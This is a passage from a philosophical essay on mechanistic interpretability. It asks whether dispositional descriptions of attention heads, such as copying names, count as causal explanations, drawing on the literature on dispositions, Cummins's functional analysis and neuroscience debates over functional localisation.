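where a₁ and a₂ are the amounts of attention on the two names. The number k is the strength of the copying, meaning how far full attention to a name raises it above the others. It is 5 for both heads. The two heads therefore share a disposition, which is to copy names with a strength of 5, but this disposition has a different causal basis in each.

### The argument that dispositions cause nothing

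Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, held that every disposition has a causal basis (the Causal Thesis), that the basis is distinct from the disposition (the Distinctness Thesis), and that dispositions are not causally active (the Impotence Thesis). They derived the Impotence Thesis from the other two. McKitrick, who calls this the "No Work" argument, sets it out in full:

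1. Every disposition has a causal basis.
2. The causal basis is distinct from the disposition.
3. In the right circumstances, the causal basis is sufficient for the manifestation.
4. If one set of properties is sufficient to bring about an effect, no other property helps to cause it.
5. So a disposition does not help to cause its manifestation.

If the argument works for Head A, the nine weights raised the score of "Mary" and the head's tendency to copy did not contribute.

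Premise 1 rests partly on determinism. In a deterministic world, a glass that someone knocks is either certain to break or certain not to, and it is fragile only if it is certain to break. Some condition must then be sufficient for the breaking, and the causal basis is what the glass contributes to that condition. McKitrick replies that determinism guarantees only that the same past and the same laws lead to the same future, not that every event has a cause. She also defends the possibility of "bare" dispositions, which have no separate basis, and electric charge may be one. But these doubts cannot exempt the copying head from the argument, since we know its basis.

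Premise 2 rests mainly on multiple realisation, the idea that different underlying properties can give rise to the same disposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some things are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between their molecules. If fragility were identical with each of these properties, they would be identical with each other, but they aren't. The same argument applies to heads A and B, whose weights differ. If copying were identical with both A's weights and B's, those weights would be the same.

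Premise 3 follows from arithmetic, because multiplying by the nine weights gives the head's whole contribution once we fix the attention and the rest of the network.

That leaves premise 4, which McKitrick calls the Exclusion Principle. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argued that because the causal basis is already a sufficient explanation of the breaking, "there is nothing left for any other properties of the object to do".

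### Whether one cause leaves no room for another

The Exclusion Principle is attractive because it stops us from counting causes twice. If two stones hit a window at once and either alone would have broken it, the breaking is overdetermined. Such cases are rare, but if a disposition and its basis were both sufficient causes, one would occur every time something fragile broke, which Ned Block called "bizarre, systematic over-determination".

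One reply is that some overdetermination is ordinary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jonathan Schaffer's example of a big rock that hits a window, where either half of the rock would have been enough to break it. McKitrick adds that we are suspicious of coincidences between separate events, as with the two stones, whereas a disposition and its basis are properties of one object.

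She adapts an example from Stephen Yablo to show how odd the principle is. A crude scale indicates only whether a package weighs more than 20 pounds. Someone puts a 21-pound package on it and the scale tips. Under the Exclusion Principle, we must choose whether the package tipped the scale because it weighed 21 pounds or because it weighed more than 20, but both properties seem to have been causes. Weighing 21 pounds entails weighing more than 20, so it is no coincidence that the package had both properties.

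The weights of Head A similarly entail its copying. Anyone can deduce from the nine numbers in the final matrix that the head copies names with a strength of 5. This deduction takes only simple arithmetic, whereas deducing fragility from molecular structure requires the laws of nature. If entailment removes the appearance of coincidence in the case of the package, it should do so for Head A too.

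The Exclusion Principle is also a problem for people who hope to use it to defend precise descriptions. Weights are numbers, and different computers can store the same numbers in physically different ways. The electrical states of a particular chip are sufficient for the network's output, so by the Exclusion Principle neither the weights nor a contribution of 3.5 to "Mary" helps to cause that output. McKitrick argues more generally that if only the most fundamental properties are causes, the large-scale properties that we regularly observe may be powerless. Anyone who says that weights or contributions explain a network's behaviour must therefore reject the principle or find a reason to stop at the level of the network instead of going down to the chip.

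However, rejecting the Exclusion Principle does not establish that copying is a cause. Weighing 21 pounds also entails weighing less than 30, but weighing less than 30 had nothing to do with tipping the scale. Similarly, Head A's weights entail that the head never adds more than 10 to any score, but this doesn't help to explain "Mary". Some further test has to separate the relevant general properties from the irrelevant ones.

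### Identifying the disposition with its basis

One can also avoid the argument's conclusion by rejecting premise 2. David Armstrong held that a disposition is identical with its causal basis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his reasoning, dispositions are by definition whatever properties play certain causal roles, and causal bases are the properties that in fact play those roles. Fragility would then cause the glass to break, because it would be the molecular structure that causes the breaking.

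Multiple realisation is the obvious objection, and it is more than a theoretical possibility in networks. Elhelo and Geva found many heads in GPT-2 small that copy names, and it would be surprising if they all had the same weights. Two kinds of identity theory try to accommodate this.

On one kind of view, a disposition is identical with the disjunction of all its bases. Having the disposition to copy names, for example, is having A's weights, or B's weights, or any others that would produce the copying. As McKitrick recounts, David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim doubted that such disjunctions can be causes, because their members may have little in common. She thinks it depends on the case. Opiates differ in chemical structure, but they all bind to the same receptors in the brain, so they form a reasonable natural group. By contrast, the things that provoke an animal may have nothing in common except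 that they provoke it, because one is red, another moves in a certain way, and another smells of blood.

Copying heads seem more like the opiates. In the grids above, a head copies if the entry for the attended name is the largest in its row. This condition is only about the head's weights, so we can check it without running the network on any sentence. We could therefore identify copying with a general property of the weights instead of one exact setting. A head's own weights can't determine whether it supplies the indirect object, since other heads have to direct its attention. The encyclopedia gives a similar example from Sydney Shoemaker, in which a key loses its disposition to open his front door when someone changes the lock, even though the key stays the same.

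The condition on the weights is simple only because the final matrix in the example is simple. In a real network, researchers must multiply a head's weights by other matrices to see whether it copies, and copying is a matter of degree. This weakens the comparison with opiates, but a property that is complicated to calculate can still be real.

Stephen Mumford defended the other kind of identity theory, on which copying in general isn't identical with any one set of weights, but each instance of copying is identical with an instance of some basis. Head A's copying, for example, is just Head A's having its nine weights. McKitrick argues that a similar proposal counts too many properties as causes. If the package's weighing more than 20 pounds is the same instance as its weighing 21 pounds, then so is its weighing less than 30 pounds, and we would have to say that weighing less than 30 pounds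 tipped the scale. In the same way, this version of the theory makes copying a cause of "Mary" only by making irrelevant properties causes too. Head A's never adding more than 10 to any score, for instance, would be the same instance as its having the nine weights, and would therefore also be a cause of "Mary".

### Explaining without causing

Frank Jackson, who co-wrote the original argument, believed that dispositions can explain things even though they don't cause them. Someone who says that a glass broke because it was fragile tells us that it broke because of the nature of the glass and not, for example, because it was struck in an unusual way. McKitrick quotes Jackson's conclusion that fragility is "causally relevant" in a wide sense but "does not actually cause the breaking".

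Jackson and Philip Pettit developed this idea in 1990 under the name "program explanation". A property programs for an effect if its presence ensures that there is another property that produces the effect. Fragility, for example, ensures that the glass has some structure or other that will make it break when struck. They compare such a property to a computer program, which ensures that the right physical processes take place in the machine without being one of those processes.

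Copying fits this account well. If we know that a head copies names with a strength of 5, we know that it has some set of weights, whether A's or B's, that will produce a margin of 2.5 in the original sentence. If developers retrained the network from a different random starting point and ended up with B's weights, the program explanation would still hold, but a list of A's weights would no longer describe the network. The explanation therefore contains information that the list lacks about what the two networks have in common.

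However, someone who believes that only a component's precise role can be part of a causal explanation could accept everything Jackson and Pettit say about program explanation. Describing a component as copying would then inform us that a cause exists, but the copying would not itself be a cause. This is close to the idea that general descriptions are helpful summaries. The distinction between producing an effect and ensuring that something produces it also depends on the Exclusion Principle or something like it. Without such a principle, there is less reason to deny that copying is a cause.

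Program explanation also allows descriptions that contain very little information. For example, a power to cause sleep ensures that opium has some property that causes sleep. "A head for indirect objects" would also be allowed, since a head that fits this description must have some property that, with the rest of the network in place, raises the score of the indirect object. Program explanation provides no criterion for deciding which of these descriptions are worth giving.

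### When a disposition is an empty explanation

The complaint about opium comes from Molière's play *Le Malade imaginaire*, in which a character says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". This seems to mean only that opium has the power to put people to sleep. Critics of dispositional explanation suspect that all such explanations are like this.

Some philosophers turned this joke into an argument about causation. McKitrick attributes one version to Block, who argued that because the connection between dormitivity and sleep is already intelligible as a matter of logic, we have no reason to suppose there is a causal connection as well. McKitrick replies that a logical connection between two descriptions doesn't rule out a causal connection between the things they describe. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, but the fire still had a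 cause. Similarly, the sun causes sunburn, even though sunburn is by definition a burn from the sun.

Jackson's related argument appeals to Hume's principle that a cause might not have produced its effect. Fragility always involves a property that leads to breaking, so on Jackson's view it is too closely tied to breaking to cause it. McKitrick answers that every fragile thing must have some property that leads to breaking, but fragility need not be that property in every case. She adds that many philosophers reject Hume's principle. Networks give another reason for doubt, because a causal basis that includes the final matrix also fixes the scores by arithmetic. Ruling out causes so closely tied to their effects would therefore rule out the basis as well as the disposition.

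These replies show that an uninformative statement can still be a true causal statement. But the statement remains uninformative, which was the point of Molière's joke. Whether a description of a head is empty depends on what the description is supposed to explain.

Suppose someone asks why the network wrote the indirect object, and a researcher answers that it has a head for indirect objects. This is close to saying that the network wrote the indirect object because part of it makes it write indirect objects. The answer has some content, of the kind Jackson found in fragility. It locates the cause in one head, and so excludes the possibility that the network prefers "Mary" to "John" after any sentence about drinks. But it doesn't explain how the head works, and the main evidence for the description is the same behaviour that needs explaining.

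"A head that copies what it attends to" is a better answer to the same question. It doesn't mention indirect objects, so it can explain why the network wrote one only if we add the separate fact that the head attended mostly to "Mary". It also applies to sentences that have no indirect object, and researchers can test for copying without the indirect-object task. For example, Wang and colleagues' copy score depends only on what a head would write if it attended fully to a name.

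The same description is empty when the question is why full attention to "Mary" raises the score of "Mary". Replying that the head copies what it attends to only restates that fact. A useful answer would refer to the weights, such as the entry of 5 in the first row of Head A's grid. Conversely, "a head for indirect objects" might be informative to an engineer who wants to know why deleting a certain head damaged the network's writing about gifts. Whether a description is empty therefore depends on the question it is used to answer.

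A disposition may also be a reasonable starting point even when it explains little. McKitrick observes that we can say more about opium, which contains substances such as morphine that resemble the body's own peptides and bind to opiate receptors in the brain. Armstrong thought that people who cite a disposition expose themselves to Molière's ridicule and that "if we did nothing further, we would deserve it". With a neural network we can always go further, because we can examine the weights, although working out what they do may be very hard.

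### Tests of causal relevance

Whether copying is a cause depends on what we require of causes. In *Are Dispositions Causally Relevant?*, McKitrick (2005) discusses six proposed marks of causal relevance: explanatory power, counterfactual dependence, lawfulness, exclusion, independence and minimal sufficiency. She concludes that the accounts that are most plausible on independent grounds imply that dispositions are causally relevant.

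The table below applies a simple version of each criterion to the two descriptions of the toy head. The effect being explained is that the network preferred "Mary", the indirect object, to "John".

| Criterion | "Copies what it attends to" | "Supplies the indirect object" |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory power: does it help us to understand the effect? | Yes, together with the attention | Only a little |
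| Counterfactual dependence: without it, would the effect have been absent? | Yes, if the head would otherwise have done nothing to the names | Yes, if nothing else favoured "Mary" |
| Lawfulness: does it figure in a general rule? | Yes, the margin is k times the difference in attention | Only while other heads direct the attention correctly |
| Exclusion: is nothing else already sufficient? | No, the weights are | No, the weights and the attention are |
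| Independence: can we state it without mentioning the effect? | Yes | No |
| Minimal sufficiency: does it belong to a set of conditions that is just enough for the effect? | Yes, with the attention and no stronger opposing influence | Yes, but almost by definition |

Copying fails only the exclusion test, which we have good reason to distrust because of the example of the package on the scale. "Supplies the indirect object" gets much the same results as copying except on lawfulness and independence. The difference in independence matters most, because the independence test identifies what is wrong with a dormitive virtue.

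Each of the criteria is open to dispute. In her thesis, McKitrick describes Block's example of a metal rod that heats up and sets off a bomb. Because of what the rod is made of, its electrical conductivity rises whenever its thermal conductivity does. The bomb wouldn't have exploded if the electrical conductivity hadn't risen, but it was the thermal conductivity that mattered. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not enough for causation. Minimal sufficiency isn't enough either. For example, it may be true of a refrigerator that if it hums, it lowers the temperature. This conditional fact and the humming together guarantee that the food stays cold, and neither does so alone, but the humming doesn't cool anything.

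A case like the metal rod could easily arise in a network. Suppose training always produces copying along with a small side effect, such as the 0.3 that the original toy head added to "Marie" when it attended to "Mary". A head without the side effect would then also lack the copying, so the preference for "Mary" over "John" would seem to depend on the side effect. To find the real cause, we have to change either the copying or the side effect while keeping the other fixed.

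### Changing the disposition itself

James Woodward's interventionism requires us to test a supposed cause by changing it while everything else stays fixed. A researcher can do this by setting the "Marie" entry to zero and leaving the rest of the head's weights alone. The margin between "Mary" and "John" doesn't change, so the side effect is not a cause of it.

The researcher can then replace Head A's nine weights. Setting them all to zero reduces the margin from 2.5 to zero. Using Head B's weights instead leaves the margin at 2.5, although all nine numbers are different. These results suggest that the margin depends on the weights only through the strength of the copying. This is good evidence that copying of this strength is a cause of the preference.

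One difficulty is that the weights determine whether the head copies, so nobody can change whether it copies while holding everything else fixed, if "everything else" includes the weights. An interventionist can reply that the weights are not a separate factor that needs to be held fixed. When we ask whether the temperature of a gas affects its pressure, we don't insist on heating the gas without changing the motion of its molecules.

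The other difficulty is that the question "What would have happened if the head hadn't copied?" has no single answer, because a head can stop copying in many ways. If the researcher sets the weights to zero, the preference for "Mary" disappears. If the researcher changes every 5 in the grid to −5, the head adds −3.5 to "Mary" and −1 to "John", so "John" leads by 2.5. If the researcher replaces the grid with one that adds 5 to "Mary" whichever name the head attends to, the head no longer copies, but "Mary" leads by 4.5.

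Intervening on the strength k solves this problem, as long as the grids are ones in which the formula for the margin holds. With 0.5 more attention on "Mary" than on "John", a strength of 5 gives a margin of 2.5, a strength of 3 gives 1.5, and a strength of 0 gives 0. The dispositional explanation is now more exact than "copies names", which is too vague by itself to support such predictions, but it is still general because the formula applies to every sentence and every pair of names.

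Ordinary ablations and patches are limited evidence for dispositions, because they usually show only that a head's contribution mattered on a particular run. Suppose that a stuck head adds 3.5 to "Mary" and 1 to "John" in every sentence, whatever it attends to. Ablating it in the original sentence would have the same effect as ablating Head A. A researcher could tell the two heads apart by moving their attention from "Mary" to "John". Head A would then add more to "John", while the stuck head would still add more to "Mary".

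### Proportionality

Even if the weights and the copying are both causes, one of them may be a better explanation. According to the idea of proportionality, a cause should be neither more nor less specific than its effect requires. *Proportionality* (2021) traces this idea to a 1992 article by Yablo. In Yablo's example, a pigeon called Sophie has been trained to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. We could say that she pecked because the target was red or because it was scarlet. Yablo prefers "red" because "scarlet" leaves out that she would have pecked at other shades of red too.

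In the network case, Head A's exact weights correspond to scarlet and its copying corresponds to red. The network would still have preferred "Mary" to "John" by the same margin if Head A had had Head B's weights. An explanation that lists A's weights leaves this out and may give the impression that each number was essential.

Yablo also made the stronger claim that the scarlet colour did not cause the pecking. This is harder to accept, because by the same reasoning Head A's weights did not cause the preference for "Mary", although setting them to zero would remove it. The example of the scale suggests that both the general property and the specific one can be causes. Defending dispositional explanation requires only the weaker claim that the general description is sometimes the better one.

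How specific the best description is depends on the effect. A pigeon whose trainer had taught it to peck only at scarlet would require the narrower description. With heads, we can see this by asking for different facts about the same output:

- To explain why "Mary" scored higher than "John", it is enough that the head copies with some positive strength and attended more to "Mary".
- To explain why the head produced a margin of 2.5, we also need the strength of 5 and the 0.5 difference in attention.
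- To explain why the head raised the score of "Mary" by 3.5, we need to know more about its weights, because Head B would have raised it by only 2.6.

This last difference can matter when another word, such as "the", is also a likely continuation. If neither head affects the score of "the", Head A gives "Mary" a better chance of overtaking it. Proportionality therefore doesn't always favour general descriptions. "Copies names" is too general when the effect is an exact score, and a list of weights is too specific when the effect is a preference that many sets of weights would produce.

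### One output and many

For a single output, proportionality may seem to support neither the weights nor the copying as the explanation. The stuck head would have made the same contribution as Head A to the original sentence, and the network would still have written "Mary". The output depended on some head contributing enough to "Mary", not on whether that head would have copied a different name in a different sentence. This supports the view that a component's actual contribution explains its effect on an output.

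But we can also ask why the head made that contribution. The stuck head did so because it always favours "Mary". Head A did so because it copies what it attends to and attended mostly to "Mary". The disposition can therefore help explain even a single output, by explaining the head's contribution to it. The explanation also needs the stimulus, just as a vase's fragility doesn't explain why it broke on Tuesday unless someone knocked it over that day.

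Only part of the disposition matters in the single case, however. The original sentence doesn't mention Anna, so we could change the third row of Head A's grid without affecting the margin between "Mary" and "John". In this simple head, "copies names" summarises three separate facts about the weights, and the margin depends on only two of them. Someone who wants to explain just this output could say that the head copies "Mary" and "John". Real networks don't usually keep each name in a separate place, so changing how a head copies one name might well change how it copies others. We need experiments to find out whether a general disposition has a single basis, because we can't tell from the general description alone.

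Copying was more than we needed to explain a single output, but explaining a pattern over many sentences requires about that much. Suppose that in three sentences Head A gives the right name 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 more attention than the wrong one, and the margins are 2.5, 1.5 and 3.5. Each margin is five times the difference in attention, and this factor is the strength of the copying. It also correctly predicts a margin of 2 in a fourth sentence, where the difference in attention is 0.4. The stuck head was as good as Head A for one sentence, but it would fail whenever the right answer was "John" or "Anna".

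The dormitive virtue problem can recur here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an analysis by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman on which an object has a disposition if it would produce the manifestation in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. If "tends to copy names" means only that the head would copy a name in most cases, it explains little about why the head copied names in most of 100,000 test sentences. It does cover untested cases as well, but to explain why the cases are alike, a researcher has to connect the tendency with something that stays the same across them, such as the condition that the largest entry in each row of the grid is the one for the attended name.

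Copying explains why a name's score depends on the attention it receives, but not why the network so often gives the right answer. If the head attended to the repeated name in every sentence, it would copy just as reliably, but the network would be wrong every time. To explain the correct answers, we also need to know the dispositions of the heads that direct attention away from the repeated name, and how the heads connect.

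## The view that a component's function depends on its context

When we explain the network's right answers by the dispositions of several heads and the connections between them, we use what Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, called the analytical strategy. We break down something a system can do into simpler things its parts can do, then show how the parts produce the result together. Cummins's example is an assembly line. A worker can do many things, but the worker's function on the line is whatever we must mention to explain how the line makes its product. If the line makes several products, a skill irrelevant to one may be the worker's function in making another.

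Cummins turned this idea into a definition, which we can paraphrase as follows:

x functions as a φ in s, relative to an analysis A of the capacity of s to ψ, if and only if x is able to φ in s, and A adequately explains the capacity to ψ partly by citing that ability.

In the toy example, x is the head, s is the network, φ is copying the attended name, and ψ is supplying the indirect object. A is the explanation in which an earlier head steers attention away from the repeated name and the toy head copies the other name.

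On this definition, attributing a function includes attributing a disposition, but the disposition isn't enough, since something may be able to pump and never serve as a pump. "The heart functions as a pump" sounds true without any context only because we assume we are explaining circulation. "The heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong, but Cummins remarks that it wouldn't sound odd if we were explaining a psychological capacity that depended on the heart's regular thumps.

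A single operation can also have several functions. Cummins mentions stirring, which does different things in different recipes and even at different points in the same recipe. Suppose the toy network can also continue a repeated list, so that after "Mary, John, Anna, Mary, John" it writes "Anna". An earlier head directs attention to the name that followed "John" the first time, and the toy head copies it. The toy head has the same weights and copies with the same strength in both capacities, but copying supplies the name of the person who receives the gift in the explanation of the first and continues the list in the explanation of the second.

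Cummins also gives a criterion, which program explanation lacked, for when such an analysis is worth having. An analysis is more interesting when the parts' abilities are simpler than the system's, when they are of a different type, and when the organisation of the parts explains more of what the system can do. We learn little from hearing that the circulatory system makes a noise because each of its parts makes a noise. By this standard too, "copies what it attends to" is a better description than "a head for indirect objects", because copying is much simpler than finding an indirect object, and the arrangement of the heads accounts for the difference.

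The definition also doesn't require the part to be indispensable. Cummins rejected Ernest Nagel's proposal that a part's function is something the system could not do without that part. The function of the left kidney is to remove waste from the blood, although a healthy right kidney could normally do this alone. Similarly, when backup heads in GPT-2 small take over after an ablation, the ablated heads may still have had a function.

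### One brain region and many tasks

Neuroscientists face the same problem on a larger scale, because most regions of the brain take part in many tasks. *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses* (Klein, 2012) discusses part of the left fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain. Laurent Cohen and colleagues reported in 2000 that this region was more active when people looked at words than at checkerboards, and concluded that it identifies the visual forms of words. But Cathy Price and Karl Friston pointed out in 2005 that the region also responds in many other experiments, including some where people name patches of colour or read braille.

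Inferring a function from activity is therefore risky. Suppose that in a collection of 200 experiments, the region is active in all 20 that involve recognising printed words and in 60 of the other 180. If we know only that the region was active in an experiment, the probability that the experiment involved recognising printed words is 20/(20 + 60), or 25 per cent.

Price and Friston thought the label was too specific. They wanted to give each region a single function that would explain all its activity, and for this region they proposed "sensorimotor integration", which means combining information from the senses with information about movement. If every task that activates the region requires such integration, we can infer with certainty from its activity that integration is taking place. They wanted to abandon labels such as "word form identification" because they thought the brain processes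 words through interactions between early visual stages and later reading stages, with no single area devoted to word processing.

Klein illustrates their idea with a subroutine that computes Fourier transforms, which convert a signal such as a sound wave into the frequencies that make it up. An image program uses the subroutine to find fine detail to discard, while an audio program uses it to separate channels. We could say that the subroutine has two functions, or that it does the same thing whenever a program calls it.

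Klein replies that "sensorimotor integration" is true but too vague, because nearly all of the cortex does it. So the label can't explain why this region, rather than another, is active when people read. The equivalent label for the toy head would be "moves information from one position to another". Every attention head does this, so the label can't explain why ablating this one changes the answer.

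Klein's counterexample is a truck with an engine brake. Normally the pistons compress fuel and air and drive the wheels. When the engine brake is on, they use power from the wheels to compress air, which slows the truck. He says that the most general description of a piston's job would be that it speeds the truck up, slows it down or keeps its speed steady, and that this is true of everything under the hood.

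But Klein's account of the two cases suggests a better general description, which is that the piston compresses gas in a cylinder. That description is informative, and it isn't true of the radiator or the battery. Klein's own description is empty because it lists the piston's possible effects on the truck and leaves out what the piston itself does. His example therefore counts against general descriptions of a part's role, but not of its operation.

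### Assigning functions by context

Klein's alternative is to keep the specific labels and attach each one to a context. We can then reason as follows:

1. In context C, the function of region R is F.
2. R is active in context C′.
3. C′ is a case of C.
4. So in C′, the function of R is F.

The argument is valid, but it is often hard to tell whether its third premise is true. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues found that one region responded differently to faces and houses, and took this as evidence of a specialised module for faces. Alumit Ishai and colleagues made the same comparison and concluded that one distributed process recognises both. The two groups disagreed partly about whether looking at a face and looking at a house are different tasks or two versions of one task.

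Klein thinks the context is, strictly, the network of regions that are working together, and researchers use tasks only as a rough guide to it. They can test how well tasks serve as a guide. For example, Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues collected experiments on four supposed components of self-control and trained a classifier to tell from patterns of brain activity which component an experiment had studied. The classifier distinguished most of the components fairly well but had trouble with task switching, which suggests that task switching may not be a separate kind of process.

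Daniel Burnston defends a similar view in an essay on functional localisation for iCog. His main example is MT, a visual area that textbooks describe as detecting motion. Over 93 per cent of its cells also respond to coarse depth (roughly how far away an object is), and many do so even when nothing is moving. Most also respond to the tilt and slant of surfaces. The same response in MT might therefore represent motion in one context and depth in another.

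Burnston recommends describing such an area with an open-ended list. The list for MT would include motion in some contexts, coarse depth in others, and perhaps something else in contexts nobody has studied. It can still distinguish MT from its neighbours. Area V4 also responds to motion and depth, but in different contexts, and it can represent bulges towards the viewer, which MT can't.

Michael Anderson's theory of neural reuse (2010) seems to let us give a brain circuit a single description again. He argued that evolution and learning often put existing circuits to new uses, and that the circuits often keep their old ones. If a circuit's inner workings stay the same across uses, we could describe it by the computation it performs. Rathkopf (2013) makes a related point in *Localization and Intrinsic Function*. He argues that no brain area is the tennis forehand area, because playing a forehand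 is a behavioural task, and no area has a behavioural task as its principal function.

Burnston calls this approach computational absolutism and thinks it fails for MT. Neuroscientists have several good computational models of MT, but each covers only part of what it does. A more general model might cover everything, but the most general ones in neuroscience apply to almost every brain area, so they can't explain what is special about MT. Klein's complaint about vagueness applies here too, and it is harder to answer because nobody has found an equivalent of "compresses gas" for MT.

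A circuit put to a new use may or may not keep its old computation, so reuse alone doesn't settle the dispute. *Cognitive Ontology*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, cites a later book by Anderson (2014) for the possibility that the best description of a region's function depends on what is happening elsewhere in the brain.

Some philosophers doubt that we have to choose between the two approaches. McCaffrey (2015), in *The Brain's Heterogeneous Functional Landscape*, argues that brain areas, like genes and organs, can have several functions in different ways, so neither Price and Friston's approach nor Klein's will suit every area. Hensel, in *Poetic justice*, replies that the two approaches don't really conflict. This seems right about the Fourier subroutine, for which we can give both the general description and the specific ones, but MT may have no informative general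 description.

### How experimenters choose a function

Contextualists need a way to find out which function a part has in a given context. Mace (2025), in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, argues that they have no satisfactory account of how to do so, and in effect just stipulate the functions. She identifies two ways neuroscientists assign a function to part of a circuit. They may rely on earlier research into what the part does, or use what she calls subtractive analysis, varying something to eliminate alternatives.

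Her example of the first method comes from the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, where researchers in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory identified cells that were active while mice explored an unfamiliar place. They then used light to reactivate those cells while the mice were learning to fear a different place. When the mice returned to the first place, where nothing bad had happened, they froze in fear. The researchers concluded that the cells stored a memory of the first place, partly because earlier work had located stored memories in this region.

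Mace points out that at least six functions fit the results. The dentate gyrus might do any of the following:

- store the whole memory
- store part of it
- hold an index to a memory that the cortex stores
- keep similar memories separate
- complete a memory from a partial cue
- play a supporting role that allows another structure to do one of these things

The intervention showed that the cells affect behaviour, but it didn't rule out either of two incompatible roles, storing the memory or indexing a memory stored elsewhere. Similarly, ablating a head can show that the head matters without showing whether it passes on a name or a position.

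Mace's example of subtractive analysis comes from Brian Bernier and colleagues, who used light to switch off the dentate gyrus at different stages of a similar experiment. Switching it off during training showed that the mice needed it to form the memory. Switching it off later, when the mice were back where they had received shocks, didn't stop them from remembering, which suggested that the region plays no part in retrieving memories.

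The researchers then added a second place that was similar but safe, and let some of the mice explore it before training. With the dentate gyrus off, mice that had not seen the safe place beforehand froze there more than control mice did, and mice that had seen it froze less than expected in the dangerous place. Bernier and colleagues inferred that the mice were confusing the two places, and that the dentate gyrus therefore does contribute to retrieval when a mouse has to tell similar places apart.

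This experiment gives contextualists a partial answer to Mace's complaint. The region's contribution to retrieval appeared only when the experimenters changed the context, and they didn't have to stipulate the result. Mace concedes that subtractive analysis involves stipulation too, because researchers choose, somewhat arbitrarily, which candidate functions to test. She is undecided about how much this should worry us.

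The danger she complains of is real, however. Suppose a head copies names in some sentences and not in others, and a researcher says that its function is to copy names "in copying contexts". No experiment could refute this. To say something informative, a contextualist must identify the context without looking at what the head did, for example as a sentence in which one name occurs twice.

Researchers who study neural networks can avoid one of the difficulties that Mace describes. Neuroscientists can't hold the rest of a brain circuit constant while they change one part, so they struggle to separate that part's contribution from what happens before and after it. In a neural network, an experimenter can store the output of every other component and keep it fixed. But researchers still have to think of the candidate functions themselves. For example, a swap can separate the identity and position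 hypotheses about a copying head only if somebody has already proposed both.

### More than one way to divide a network

So far we have assumed that the parts are given and only their functions are in dispute. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether there is a single true way to divide a network into parts. They compare networks with living things, which biologists study as ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules. A neuron's firing can be a simple step in one explanation and the result of ion channels opening and closing in another. Neither explanation describes the real mechanism any more than the other does.

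Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, which holds that understanding a system often requires several models that divide it up differently and serve different purposes. On this view, we should judge a decomposition by how well it helps us understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. One popular method finds more or fewer features in the same network depending on the researcher's settings. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct list of features, so this variation may not be a failure of the method.

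Pluralism about parts is different from contextualism about functions. One researcher might treat the toy head and the earlier head that steers it as separate components, while another might treat the pair as a single component that writes whichever name occurs once. Both would describe the same network on the same sentence, and the better division depends on their purpose. To predict what happens after ablating only the earlier head, they need the first division. A contextualist, by contrast, can keep the division fixed and say that a head's function changes from sentence to sentence.

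Pluralism makes general descriptions easier to accept, because it doesn't assume that an exact account of the smallest parts must be the real explanation. It conflicts with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's belief in a single ideal account of a model's behaviour. A pluralist can still reject some descriptions, such as the claim that the toy head detects verbs, which is false however we divide the network.

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) draw on the history of neuroscience to warn that finding a component doesn't explain what it does. Many interpretability researchers use ablation or patching to locate a part that affects some behaviour, without specifying how that part works. Neuroscientists had long known which circuits help process speech, but they understood those circuits much better after working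 out what computational steps the task might require.

Vilas and colleagues also warn that brain parts rarely correspond one-to-one with functions, and that researchers often choose a level of description out of habit. They add that the behaviour itself can be misread, since a network that separates pictures of animals from pictures of objects may have learned something general about animals, or may rely on the pictures' backgrounds.

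This last point matters for contextualism because a researcher may attach a function to the wrong context. Suppose we say that the toy head supplies the indirect object in sentences about gifts. If the earlier head responds only to the repetition of a name, then the relevant context is "one of two names occurs twice", whether or not the sentence is about a gift. The description in terms of gifts would fit every test sentence but would not cover "Mary and John argued, and then John apologised to", where the same heads perform the same function.

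### Whether functions tied to contexts can generalise

A common objection to contextualism is that it gives up the main advantage of a general description, its coverage of new cases. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that we need to know how a network works beyond particular contexts to anticipate what it will do in unfamiliar ones. They think safety depends on this, since nobody can test a network on every possible input.

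In one case, a test supported a general description over a narrower one. Chris Olah and colleagues had found neurons in an image-recognition network that seemed to detect curves. The neurons might instead have responded only to certain familiar curved objects, and describing each neuron would then have meant listing those objects. The researchers tested the neurons with artificial images and found that they responded to curves regardless of colour and of whether the shapes were filled in, which a list of familiar objects would not have predicted.

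Burnston replies that contextualists can generalise within limits. MT represents motion in moving dots, moving bars and coloured patterns, which is a substantial generalisation even though MT also does other things. When researchers study a new context, they should start by hypothesising that the area performs one of its known functions there. They may find that it does, that it performs a new function, or that it does nothing relevant. In the iCog essay, Burnston substitutes this way of guiding research for the expectation that a description will let us predict with certainty what an area will do next.

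This is a reasonable way to do research but a weak kind of explanation. The three possible outcomes cover everything that could happen, so the only prediction comes from the starting hypothesis. If researchers respond to each failure by adding a new entry to the list, their description will always fit past results but may never help them predict much about new ones. In the extreme case, the description becomes the kind of lookup table Bushnaq and colleagues warned about.

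Contextualists can make better predictions if they say in advance how context affects a component. For example, we know that a piston will slow a truck when the engine brake is on because we know how the brake changes the timing of the valves. But this also describes a general disposition with a more complicated stimulus, since the piston tends to drive the wheels when the brake is off and to resist them when it is on. Contextualism that specifies contexts well enough to make predictions is therefore close to the view that dispositions explain behaviour.

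A natural compromise is that a component's operation stays constant while its role varies. Vilas and colleagues describe an algorithm for recalling facts that illustrates this, although they don't use it to argue for the compromise. To complete "The capital of France is", the algorithm applies the same operation to the subject, "France", to the relation, "capital", and to the two together. The operation raises the scores of words associated with its input. The algorithm then combines the results and picks the word with the highest score.

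Some invented numbers show how the roles differ. We can leave aside the step that takes the subject and the relation together.

| Operation applied to | Paris | euro | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3 | 3 | 0 |
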